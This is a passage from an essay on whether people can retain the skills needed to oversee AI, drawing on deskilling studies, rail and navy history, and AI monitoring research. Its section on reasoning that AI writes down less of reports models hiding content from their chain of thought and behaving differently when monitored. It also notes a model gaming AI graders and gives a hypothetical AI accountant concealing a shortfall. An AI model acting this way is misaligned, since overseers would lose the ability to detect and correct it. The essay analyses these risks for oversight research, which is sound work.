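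Leading models differ widely on this measure. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, 4 percent. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 51 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In November, it measured 59 percent for GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, but it had replaced some of the test's questions since September, so the two Astra figures are not comparable.

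Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, answering 79 percent of questions correctly. Its net score, roughly the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, is 67, so it gets about 12 percent wrong. That implies a hallucination rate of around 57 percent, give or take a few points for rounding. Roughly one in eight of the answers it gives is wrong, and a reader who doesn't know the subject may not be able to tell which.

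These are hard questions that test what a model has memorised. The error rate is probably much lower in ordinary office work, or when the model can look things up.

Models guess partly because most tests reward it. Artificial Analysis (2025) points out that a test with no penalty for wrong answers gives developers a reason to make their models attempt every question. If a model has a chance p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and declining earns none, so guessing always pays. If a wrong answer costs a point, guessing earns

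p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

which is positive only when p is above one half. The Gemini results suggest that developers can greatly reduce guessing when they try. Even a model that never guessed could still be wrong about things it had learned incorrectly.

### Skilled people also follow wrong advice

People who have the skill to catch an error don't always catch it. Sánchez describes an experiment in which Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82 to 46 percent.

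Experience helped a lot, but even the experts accepted many of the errors. The test was harsher than real work because its system was wrong much more often than real screening systems are, and because no patient's health depended on the test answers.

People can also overlook what an AI system leaves out. In a study of ten British breast-screening readers, the median reader found 71 percent of certain cancers when working alone, but 39 percent with help from an AI system that had missed those cancers. Training may not solve this either. Physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when researchers planted errors in a model's advice, although the trial had no untrained group to show whether the course had helped.

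### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The doctors in those experiments had learned their skills without AI. Most of the direct evidence on whether such skills survive years of using AI comes from colonoscopy. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI systems mark possible growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

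*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. Afterwards the doctors used AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience. Their unassisted detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

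The fall may have had other causes. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that the centres' workload had nearly doubled, from 795 examinations to 1,382. He said this could have left doctors tired or rushed. He also doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that the doctors might only have changed their habits.

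The workload rose mainly because Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. These patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways the researchers could not adjust for. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that nobody recorded how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find.

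One of the study's figures supports these doubts. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, a smaller share than they had found without AI a few months earlier. If AI helps at all, the later patients probably had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors had less time to look. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that some of AI's apparent benefit in earlier trials came from comparing it with doctors whose unassisted work had already got worse.

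Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, mention another objection, that the number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly. The number did fall by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, and the study may have been too small to confirm the drop, so the objection is weaker than it sounds. In a published reply to letters about the study, the researchers who ran it called it hypothesis-generating and asked for better trials.

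A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured the share of examinations that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3 percent before AI and 27.2 percent after it. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI, then fell to 36.3 percent afterwards. Neither before-and-after difference was statistically significant.

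The two studies are consistent with each other. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any change in the Norwegians' habits could have worn off. The Norwegian result also allows for a moderate loss, since the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the roughly two-year study, and their improvement could have hidden some harm from AI.

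Together, the studies suggest that doctors may become less watchful while they use AI, but provide little evidence that doctors lose the skill itself. However, the studies covered short periods, and the doctors kept doing colonoscopies throughout. Nobody has yet run a comparable study on people who left a task entirely to AI for ten years.

### Learning to program with AI

There is stronger evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar Python library (a collection of ready-made code) with or without an AI assistant. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, both of which the assistant could solve completely. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50 percent and the other group 67 percent, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The AI group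 did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

The gap was largest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can tell that code is wrong and why. Shen and Tamkin think the other group did better because its members had run into errors and fixed them on their own. If they are right, the programmers who most need to catch an AI system's mistakes are getting less of the practice that would teach them how.

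How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a lot. Those who asked it for explanations or asked only conceptual questions averaged 65 to 86 percent, depending on their approach, while those who relied on it to write or fix the code averaged 24 to 39 percent. But participants chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable ones may have chosen the better methods. The experiment also covered only one session with an older chatbot, GPT-4o, and did not test whether the gap lasted.

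Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found a similar effect in a much larger experiment, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). Nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a version that gave hints designed by teachers, or with only their books and notes. During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent better than those without AI, and pupils with the tutoring version scored 127 percent better. All the pupils then took an exam without AI. Compared with pupils who had practised without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent worse, and those who had used the tutoring version scored about the same.

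The study covered one school, used a 2023 model and held exams soon after the practice sessions, so it is weak evidence of what pupils would remember a year later. Older tools also give some reason for optimism. Margondai and colleagues cite reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. But the ordinary chatbot could also decide what to calculate, which a calculator leaves to the pupil.

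### Using a second AI to check the first

If people are losing the ability to check AI, another AI system could check it for them. This works well when the checker can compare the answer with something reliable, such as a test it can run, a database or the text of a cited judgment, but it can also work without that. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code, and it found more of the deliberately inserted bugs than paid human reviewers did. The model also reported bugs that did not exist, but people working with it made fewer of these false reports than it did alone.

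The trouble comes when both systems make the same mistake. Let e be the share of answers the first AI gets wrong, s the share of those errors that the checker is bound to repeat, and m the chance that it misses any other error. The share of answers that are wrong and go undetected is

e × (s + (1 − s) × m)

Suppose one AI is wrong 5 percent of the time, and a second AI that checks its answers misses one in ten errors. If the two have no blind spot in common, only 0.5 percent of answers are wrong and undetected. If 30 percent of the first AI's errors fall in a shared blind spot, the checker misses all of those and one in ten of the rest, and the figure rises to 1.85 percent. A third AI with the same blind spot lowers it only to about 1.5 percent, so extra checkers add little, just as backup providers do when they share a weakness.

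Different language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared many models and found that, on one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random errors would match about a third of the time. More accurate models tended to have more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In the lending example, a second model trained on data from the same salaried borrowers would approve the same freelancers.

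A second AI that checks the first can still greatly reduce the need for skilled people. If two systems review 10,000 insurance claims and disagree on 300, experts can focus on those 300. But someone must be able to tell which system is right, and must also check some of the 9,700 claims on which the systems agree, because both could have made the same mistake.

### Noticing an error and correcting it

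When someone finds a fault, the AI is usually still running, so there is more time to respond than in an outage. A hospital that learns its AI misses one type of tumour can send the affected scans to people and let the AI read the rest. It can also train more staff to look for that tumour, which should take far less time than training a radiologist. Much of the skill needed to correct the AI's errors can therefore be rebuilt after the fault is found, if the harm in the meantime is tolerable.

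People need the skill to notice a fault before it occurs, because nobody starts retraining for a problem they don't know about. Suppose an AI system reads 1,000 scans a day and, after an update, begins to miss a tumour in 1 percent of them, or ten patients a day. Radiologists reread 20 randomly chosen scans each day, and the hospital investigates once they have found ten such misses. If they recognise 80 percent of the missed tumours in the scans they reread, this takes about two months, during which the AI misses roughly 625 tumours. If they recognise only 20 percent, because their skill has faded or they defer to the AI, it takes more than eight months, and the AI misses about 2,500.

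The mammogram experiment suggests that these readers should record their own opinion before they see the AI's. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), one of the published letters on the Polish study, recommends measuring doctors' performance separately with and without AI and scheduling regular work with the AI switched off.

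Rereading 20 scans a day takes only part of one radiologist's time, so a hospital could afford to have a radiologist do it even if AI did nearly all the other reading. But 20 scans a day may be too few to maintain a radiologist's skill, especially at spotting rare tumours that might turn up once a year. The hospital could add old scans whose outcomes it already knows, which would give its radiologists more practice and let the hospital measure how many tumours they miss.

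## Can people oversee AI after losing the skills it has taken over?

Oversight is people's ability to judge what an AI system does and to correct or stop it. This includes catching wrong answers, as radiologists can do by rereading a sample of scans to find tumours the system missed. It also includes noticing when a system gives correct answers while working towards the wrong goal.

Suppose a clinic tells an AI system to keep the average waiting time as low as possible. Three patients need ten minutes each, and a fourth, who has a complicated illness, needs an hour. If the doctor sees the fourth patient first, the average wait is 52.5 minutes. If the doctor sees that patient last, the average is 15 minutes, so the system always puts short cases first. When new short cases keep arriving, the patient with the complicated illness is never seen. The schedules contain no errors, and a second AI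 that compared them with the target would approve them all. Somebody has to realise that the clinic set the wrong target and have the authority to change it.

A receptionist who could never have worked out the best schedule might notice this, because the patient is sitting in the waiting room. It would be much harder to notice that an AI system was choosing gentler but less effective cancer drugs because patients rated them higher. That would probably take an oncologist. Overseers therefore need more of the old skill when ordinary people can't recognise the harm.

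The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, makes a similar distinction in its *Technical primer* (2026), which lists mistakes separately from unauthorised actions and from strategies that nobody approved. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one user's impression, but it shows why a system with a high test score may still not do what people want.

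UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, divides oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. An investigator may have months to study an unfamiliar field if the system is switched off in the meantime. But people must already have the skill to monitor a running system, just as they must to notice wrong answers.

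### Buyers that know more than they make

Manufacturers have a similar problem when they buy parts they no longer make. *Knowledge Specialization, Organizational Coupling, and the Boundaries of the Firm* (Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt, 2001) describes how aircraft engine makers bought control systems from suppliers but kept engineers who understood those systems and did research on them.

The three economists thought this knowledge was worth paying for because the technologies in an engine develop at different speeds. When engine controls changed from hydraulic and mechanical devices to digital electronics, the engine makers had to fit the new technology to the rest of the engine. Parts also affect each other unpredictably. A supplier that knows only its own part may not realise that a small change to it will cause trouble elsewhere.

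By analogy, a company whose AI writes all its software might need five engineers who understand how the systems fit together, instead of the hundred who used to write the code. That would make oversight far cheaper than keeping enough people to do all the work without AI. But the engine makers' experts were still doing research and design work, so their example doesn't show that people can keep their judgement just by reading what a supplier delivers.

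Nuclear regulators have turned this idea into a requirement. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects the operator of a nuclear site to be an "intelligent customer" for any work it gives to contractors. The operator remains responsible for safety, so its own staff must know what work the site needs, specify it, supervise it and judge the result. For example, they must be able to tell whether a contractor's welding procedure suits a pressure vessel, even if they couldn't weld the vessel themselves.

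### The Hatfield rail crash

Britain's railways show what can happen when a buyer supervises its contractors badly. When the government privatised the railways in the 1990s, it transferred the track to a company called Railtrack and the maintenance workforce to separate contractors. On 17 October 2000, a rail with fatigue cracks broke under an express train at Hatfield, north of London, and four people died. Official investigators concluded that the contractor, Balfour Beatty, had failed to manage the rail's inspection and maintenance effectively, and that Railtrack had failed to manage Balfour Beatty effectively.

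Lost expertise can't fully explain the crash, because both companies knew beforehand that the rail needed replacing. The aftermath is better evidence of lost expertise. Railtrack did not know how many other rails had dangerous cracks, so it imposed more than a thousand speed restrictions, which disrupted train travel for months.

Railtrack's successor, Network Rail, had taken maintenance back from the contractors by 2004. It could do this fairly quickly because the contractors' employees had been maintaining the track, and thousands of them changed employer. Outside experts were also available. The rail regulator had hired an American research centre, TTCI, to assess how Railtrack dealt with broken rails.

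The comparison between offshoring and AI may fail when people need a second opinion. A factory's customer can ask a rival manufacturer or a foreign engineer for one. If AI does a kind of work everywhere, there may be no independent human experts left to ask, except perhaps retired ones. A rival AI company can supply another model, but different models often make the same errors, as the previous section explained. Most professions still have plenty of human experts in 2026, so the concern is mainly what happens if people stop practising.

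### Choosing between research proposals

AI safety research, which tries to understand and reduce the risks of AI, relies heavily on judgement about goals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could tell which of two research proposals experts would prefer. Experiments often can't settle the choice between proposals, because it may depend on how future AI systems will behave.

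An AI model wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each one. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher felt strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other.

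Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60 percent of the time, where chance would be 50 percent. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the test can't rank the models reliably. But the results suggest that a model can be very good at other work without being good at judging proposals.

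The experts' advantage was less secure than the 77 percent suggests. Baig and colleagues found that the researchers agreed with each other only 53 percent of the time before discussion. Agreement rose to 68 percent after discussion when only confident judgements were counted, and rose further when a clear gap in scores was required. About 17 percent of disagreements arose because somebody had misread a proposal, 23 percent because the researchers had different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would work, and 21 percent because they disagreed about what makes a proposal valuable.

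A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong questioned the comparison because only the researchers, not the models, could discuss and revise their judgements. The test also measures agreement, not whether a project later succeeded, so the researchers might all be wrong. If the result holds more widely, an organisation that wants good human judgement should keep several experts who argue with each other, because a single expert's first impression may be worth little.

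Experts seem to matter less when a test can measure success. Anthropic had AI agents develop methods for reducing ten measurable faults in AI models. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results. Human safety researchers may therefore be most useful for choosing which problems to work on and judging whether a measurement captures what people care about.

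Other research also suggests that AI is weak at choosing directions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) collected more than 90,000 proposals from six models in four research fields. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals closest to human papers in presentation and furthest below them in expected success.

People may not keep their advantage over AI in judgement. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) describes a model trained to choose between possible next steps in long tasks, using recorded results of earlier attempts that showed which choices had been better. The model's advice raised another model's success rate from 14.6 to 33.7 percent. Safety researchers often have no such results to train on, so AI judgement may improve more slowly in their field.

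### When AI writes down less of its reasoning

People who oversee AI have had an advantage that factory supervisors lack, because many models write out their reasoning before they act. A person or another AI can read this text, called a chain of thought, for signs of trouble. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical practice to have one leading AI agent review another's actions and reasoning.

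This advantage is shrinking. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that let monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any steps, solved mathematical problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model managed only problems that would take about six minutes.

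Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only with explicit instructions and has no figures on how often it happens in ordinary use. It still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied the same two abilities at OpenAI. They call these abilities imperfect measures, but also expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

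Old professional skills could become more valuable when an AI doesn't write down its reasons. Suppose an AI accountant moves $40,000 between two subsidiaries the day before a bank reviews their accounts. Almost anyone can see the problem if the AI has written that the transfer will hide a shortfall. But if it has written nothing, only someone who understands accounting and the company's loans is likely to find the transfer suspicious.

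Even an expert accountant can't see what a model is computing internally. That takes people who study how models work, and their profession is new. Preserving old skills would not supply enough of them, so good oversight also requires training people in skills that AI never took over.

### Mathematics that people had not mastered

AI also does work that no person could do before, so there is no earlier skill to restore. In 2002, the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about puzzles made of many small constraints. Roughly, he conjectured that no efficient method can always distinguish puzzles where almost all the constraints can be met from those where hardly any can. Many results about the limits of computation depend on this conjecture. Nobody could prove it for more than 20 years, until an OpenAI model did.

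People began to understand the proof only after it existed. Aaronson writes in *Podcast about the Topic* that Dana Moshkovitz of the University of Texas at Austin studied it closely with Khot, other leading experts and GPT-6 Astra. She then gave two talks on it in Berkeley and planned a two-hour talk in Austin for 4 November 2026, with the first hour on background ideas.

None of these people could have found the proof alone, or somebody would have done so years earlier. But they knew the surrounding field well enough to understand the proof once they had it. For work that people never mastered, they probably need to preserve this neighbouring knowledge. If nobody had studied the limits of computation for 30 years, the background would have taken years to learn instead of an hour to review. Moshkovitz and her colleagues also used AI to help them understand the proof. This is safer than using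 AI to understand advice from a system that people already distrust, because a reader can check each step of a proof.

The 2027 rules of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, are meant to ensure that somebody understands each result. *Explaining the New Policies* says STOC introduced them because AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the field or why anyone cares about it. The organisers worry that such authors could not answer basic questions or describe the natural next steps.

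Every submission therefore needs a video in which an author explains the paper. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* set the length at about 20 to 30 minutes and require a human author to appear and give the talk. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. STOC's *Call for Papers* requires all listed authors to be human and to take responsibility for the work.

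The rule takes fairly little time to apply. STOC's public list had 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. At 25 minutes each, the videos would last about 690 hours in total, or about 7 hours per committee member if the 99 members split them up.

The video policy is also fairly easy to get around. An author could rehearse an explanation that AI had written, and nobody can interrupt a recording to ask a question. Even an honest video shows only that someone can explain the result, which is much easier than finding it. Still, being able to explain a result may be enough for oversight. A mathematician who understands a proof can say whether the theorem matters and where the field should go next, even if only AI could have written the proof. STOC calls the new policies experiments, and it has not yet chosen the papers for the 2027 conference.

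### Gradual disempowerment

Understanding AI's work doesn't guarantee that people can change what it does. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of society bit by bit, without any AI system rebelling or suddenly becoming much more capable. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
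2. People influence them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and also simply because these systems need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
3. As AI replaces people, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. AI may also be better than people at pursuing whatever these systems already reward, even when it harms people.
5. Losses in one area cause losses in another. Companies that profit from replacing workers, for example, can use the money to influence politics.
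6. People could eventually become unable to command resources or affect what happens, and the loss could be effectively irreversible.

Two of the pressures they describe directly affect skill. Companies that insist on strict human oversight may lose out to rivals that let AI decide. If one retailer's managers take a day to approve each order and a competitor's AI places its orders in seconds, the first retailer has a reason to stop requiring its managers' approval. People also stop investing in skills once they expect AI to take the work, which leaves employers with fewer skilled workers and another reason to use AI.

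On this view, keeping people skilled would not be enough to preserve their influence. Workers can threaten to strike because their employer needs them. If AI can do their jobs, the employer can ignore the threat, however skilled the workers are. Kulveit and colleagues extend this point to governments, arguing that a state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens than one that relies on taxing their wages.

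Governments that wanted factories back after offshoring could still pass laws, offer subsidies and place orders. Britain's government likewise still had the power to replace Railtrack. If people lost their influence over both companies and governments to AI, they might know exactly what had gone wrong but have no institution that would act on it.

But Kulveit and colleagues predict where incentives will lead and don't measure how much influence people have already lost. They note that labour has received about 60 percent of American GDP for over a century. Competition also matters less than they suggest when every competitor must follow the same law. Airlines, for example, can't undercut their rivals by skipping safety inspections, because the law requires all of them to have inspections. Governments could similarly require human approval of some AI decisions, though this is harder when some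 competing companies or countries aren't bound by the law. The claim that incentives will weaken human oversight is therefore better supported than the claim that people could never regain control.

### Judging AI by its results

One view is that people can oversee AI through outcomes, tests and institutions, without matching its skill. People already oversee a lot of work they can't do. A hospital's board doesn't need to be able to perform surgery to oversee surgeons. Airline passengers rely on accident records, licences and inspectors. Doctors prescribe drugs whose effects they could not have predicted, relying on trials that compared patients who took them with patients who did not.

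This works best when failures are frequent, visible and reversible. Statistics set a limit for rare ones. If a system fails with probability p each time, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes 3,000 trials without a failure, testers can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 uses. To show with the same confidence that it causes a disaster less than once in 100,000 uses, they would need about 300,000 trials without a disaster.

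The calculation holds only if the system behaves the same way in tests as in real use. The UK AISI found that models sometimes behave differently when they are being monitored, according to 凤凰网科技. Testers also have to know what counts as a failure. The clinic's scheduling system would pass every trial that measured only the average wait, and a gradual loss of human influence might never cause a trial to fail.

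Institutions can supply some of the missing judgement. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test their safety claims, including whether the company would notice an AI agent that was evading its monitors. The public could then rely on the evaluators without understanding the models, provided it had good reason to trust them. But evaluators need evidence as well as access. In *Suspicious Minds*, the legal scholar Christoph Winter (2026) warns that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability. A court can't easily decide who is to blame for a harmful decision if no one can establish how the system reached it.

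Institutions also depend on expertise. Airline passengers don't need to understand engineering themselves because they can rely on inspectors who do, and a drug trial needs doctors who know which side effects to look for. Oversight by results therefore requires far fewer skilled people, perhaps a few hundred inspectors and researchers instead of a whole profession. But those few have to learn their skills somewhere, and aviation inspectors have usually worked in an industry that employs thousands of engineers.

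## Can displaced skills be rebuilt, or must they be kept in practice?

Inspectors and other overseers can learn a skill that AI has taken over only if someone is left to teach it. After offshoring, a country can hire foreign workers to teach the lost skill. By contrast, a skill that AI has taken over everywhere may survive only in retired people, written records and the AI systems themselves.

A skill is lost completely only if everybody stops practicing it. People still study chess seriously decades after computers became better at it. Some countries will adopt AI more slowly than others, and licensing rules may keep people working in medicine longer than in software. But people keep up for pleasure only the skills they enjoy, and few enjoy auditing company accounts enough to do it unpaid.

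Rebuilding lost skills in knowledge work requires few new plants or suppliers, so the speed of recovery depends mostly on the number of competent teachers.

### AI as the teacher

AI could do some of the teaching. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) cites Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond's study of 5,172 customer-support agents. Agents with an AI assistant performed about as well after two months on the job as agents without one did after more than six. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues also found that part of the gain persisted while the assistant was down, which suggests that the agents had learned something. But customer support takes months to learn, so the result may not apply to jobs that take years.

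An outage that stops AI from doing a job also stops it from teaching people to do that job. An organisation could prepare for this by keeping a small model on its own computers, or by having AI write lessons and exercises in advance. But the organisation would know whether the training worked only if a few people took it every year and then did the job without AI.

Beginners are the least able to notice when AI gives unreliable results. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which medical students read misleading explanations from an AI system. Their diagnoses were less accurate than with no explanation, and their confidence no longer matched how often they were right. Tsim and colleagues call acquiring a flawed skill that looks like real learning "mis-skilling". In one respect this is worse than never-skilling, because a hospital knows when it has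 no radiologist but may not know when a radiologist's skill is flawed. The danger is smaller in programming, where students can run their code and see it fail.

People who doubt an AI system's aims have a further reason not to learn from it. If investigators suspect that an AI accountant is hiding losses, for example, they should not let it train new auditors, because it could leave out the checks that would expose it. Textbooks written before AI took over the work would be safer to learn from, as would an older model or another company's model, though those models might share some of the suspect system's errors.

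AI is therefore most useful as a teacher before anything has gone wrong, while human experts can still check its lessons.

### Refreshing a skill and learning it for the first time

People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, an effect psychologists call savings. Performance drops during a break, but LearnLab's *Savings in re-learning* explains that it improves faster the second time.

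Skills can fade quickly without practice. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), an analysis of 457 reports on skills that involve some physical movement, estimates that people who stop practising lose half of their initial gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half of their initial gains in speed after about 13 months. An older review, summarised by Econlib (2016), also found that accuracy fades faster than speed, and that mental skills fade faster than physical ones. A worker who returns in an emergency after a long break may therefore work quickly but make mistakes. These averages mostly describe people who had recently learned a task, and someone with 20 years of practice would probably lose skill more slowly.

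In 1993, the US Army tested relearning with volunteers from its Individual Ready Reserve, a pool of former soldiers it can recall in a crisis. Combat engineers who had left active duty up to ten years earlier took a five-day refresher course. Afterward, 75 percent of those who had served a full tour met the standard on a test of job knowledge, compared with 53 percent of those who had completed only entry-level training (Wisher, Kern and colleagues, 1994, *Reacquisition of Skills by Combat Engineers Mobilized From the Individual Ready Reserve*).

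Time away had no systematic effect on the results. General aptitude mattered much more: 93 percent of the soldiers in the upper half on the Army's entrance test reached the standard, compared with 47 percent of the others. But the tasks were mostly set procedures. The researchers also tested hands-on performance immediately after training each task, so the soldiers may have forgotten some of it again within weeks.

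Doctors need longer to regain their skills. *Physicians Reentering Clinical Practice* (2011) reports on 62 American physicians who wanted to return after an average of 8.1 years away, with absences ranging from 1.5 to 23 years. Assessors found 15 ready to practise independently at once. Another 43 needed moderate to considerable re-education, and four had such broad gaps that the assessors recommended they return to residency, the supervised hospital training after medical school.

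Unlike the engineers, the physicians did worse the longer they had been away. Older physicians also did worse, and because they tended to have been away longer, the study could not separate the two effects. Medicine also changes, so a doctor who left in 1995 had to learn new drugs as well as remember the old ones. A programmer who returned to coding after ten years of AI-written software would face a similar problem.

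Even so, only four of the 62 needed anything close to full retraining. An American who has never studied medicine needs four years of medical school and at least three of residency. Planners therefore have reason to count former practitioners separately from beginners. The Army's training plans made a similar distinction, allowing about two weeks for recently trained soldiers, four weeks for those who needed a longer refresher course, and up to several months for those learning a different job.

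### How the US Navy brought back celestial navigation

Sailors can find their position by measuring the angle between the horizon and the sun or a star with a sextant, noting the exact time and looking up tables. A skilled navigator may get within 1.5 miles this way, but by 1995 Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites could locate a ship to within feet. The Los Angeles Times' *In the era of GPS, Naval Academy revives celestial navigation* (2015) reports that a review begun in 1996 judged the US Naval Academy's required course in celestial navigation outdated. The Academy cut the course in 1998 and taught more computer navigation instead.

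*Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), the Navy's own account, says the Academy dropped the subject in 2006. Both dates could be right if some teaching continued after the course ended. The Navy also stopped training the fleet in the subject in 2006.

The Navy reversed its decision to drop celestial navigation training fairly soon, restoring it for ships' navigators in 2011. The Naval Academy resumed teaching it in 2015, and the Navy planned a new course for enlisted specialists for 2016. Officials and instructors gave cyberattacks, electrical failures and satellite faults as reasons. One instructor, Alex Reardon, had been on a ship that lost all power when its generators flooded. HeraldNet's *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars* quotes him as saying it was "a little bit scary" not to be very comfortable with celestial navigation at the time.

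The US Merchant Marine Academy, which trains officers for commercial ships, had never stopped teaching celestial navigation, and one of its instructors shared his materials with the Naval Academy. The Naval Academy had kept its sextants, and its new lessons drew on a standard textbook. Terry Carraway, a retired captain, had also founded a group of enthusiasts in the early 1980s to keep the skill alive, and at its peak it had more than 500 navigators. But it disbanded in 2002 because, he said, the old navigators had all died.

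The Academy restored only a modest amount of instruction in 2015. According to Ocean Navigator, students got a three-hour survey of the theory and did not learn to use a sextant in class. Officers at the Navy's Surface Warfare School, by contrast, had 26 hours of classroom work and sextant practice. The school lengthened its navigation course from four weeks to five in 2015, according to the U.S. Navy, and has since extended it to seven. The Department of War's *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet* reports that the commander of the surface fleet now requires ships to practise celestial navigation whenever they cross the open ocean.

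About five years passed before the Navy restored training for its navigators, and another 15 before the course reached its present length. An officer can learn the basics in weeks, so most of that time probably reflects how much the Navy wanted the skill. Conditions were also almost ideal, with a short gap, teachers who were still working, good textbooks and cheap instruments. Students could use GPS to check their sextant readings. An accounting firm that restored manual audits could likewise check them against its AI's results, but only while the AI still worked.

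### Where new experts come from

Refresher courses work only while there are former practitioners to take them. Lovett (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, argues that professions have produced new experts largely by accident. Law firms hired beginners to read documents and draft routine letters, and some of those beginners became experts. If AI does the routine work, firms lose their reason to hire beginners, and the training that came with the job ends too.

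A firm can still plan to hire experienced people when it needs them, as long as other firms train them. But as with the industrial commons, every firm has an incentive to let others pay for the training. A shortage would take years to appear. Experienced people on the market today started 5 to 20 years ago, so Lovett expects that if firms stopped hiring beginners in 2023, the shortage would appear between 2030 and 2045. Firms can't restore the supply of experts simply by giving up AI.

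Firms that do hire beginners may also train them less well, which employment figures would not measure. A junior analyst who uses AI can produce good reports without working through the problems that used to teach analysts their trade.

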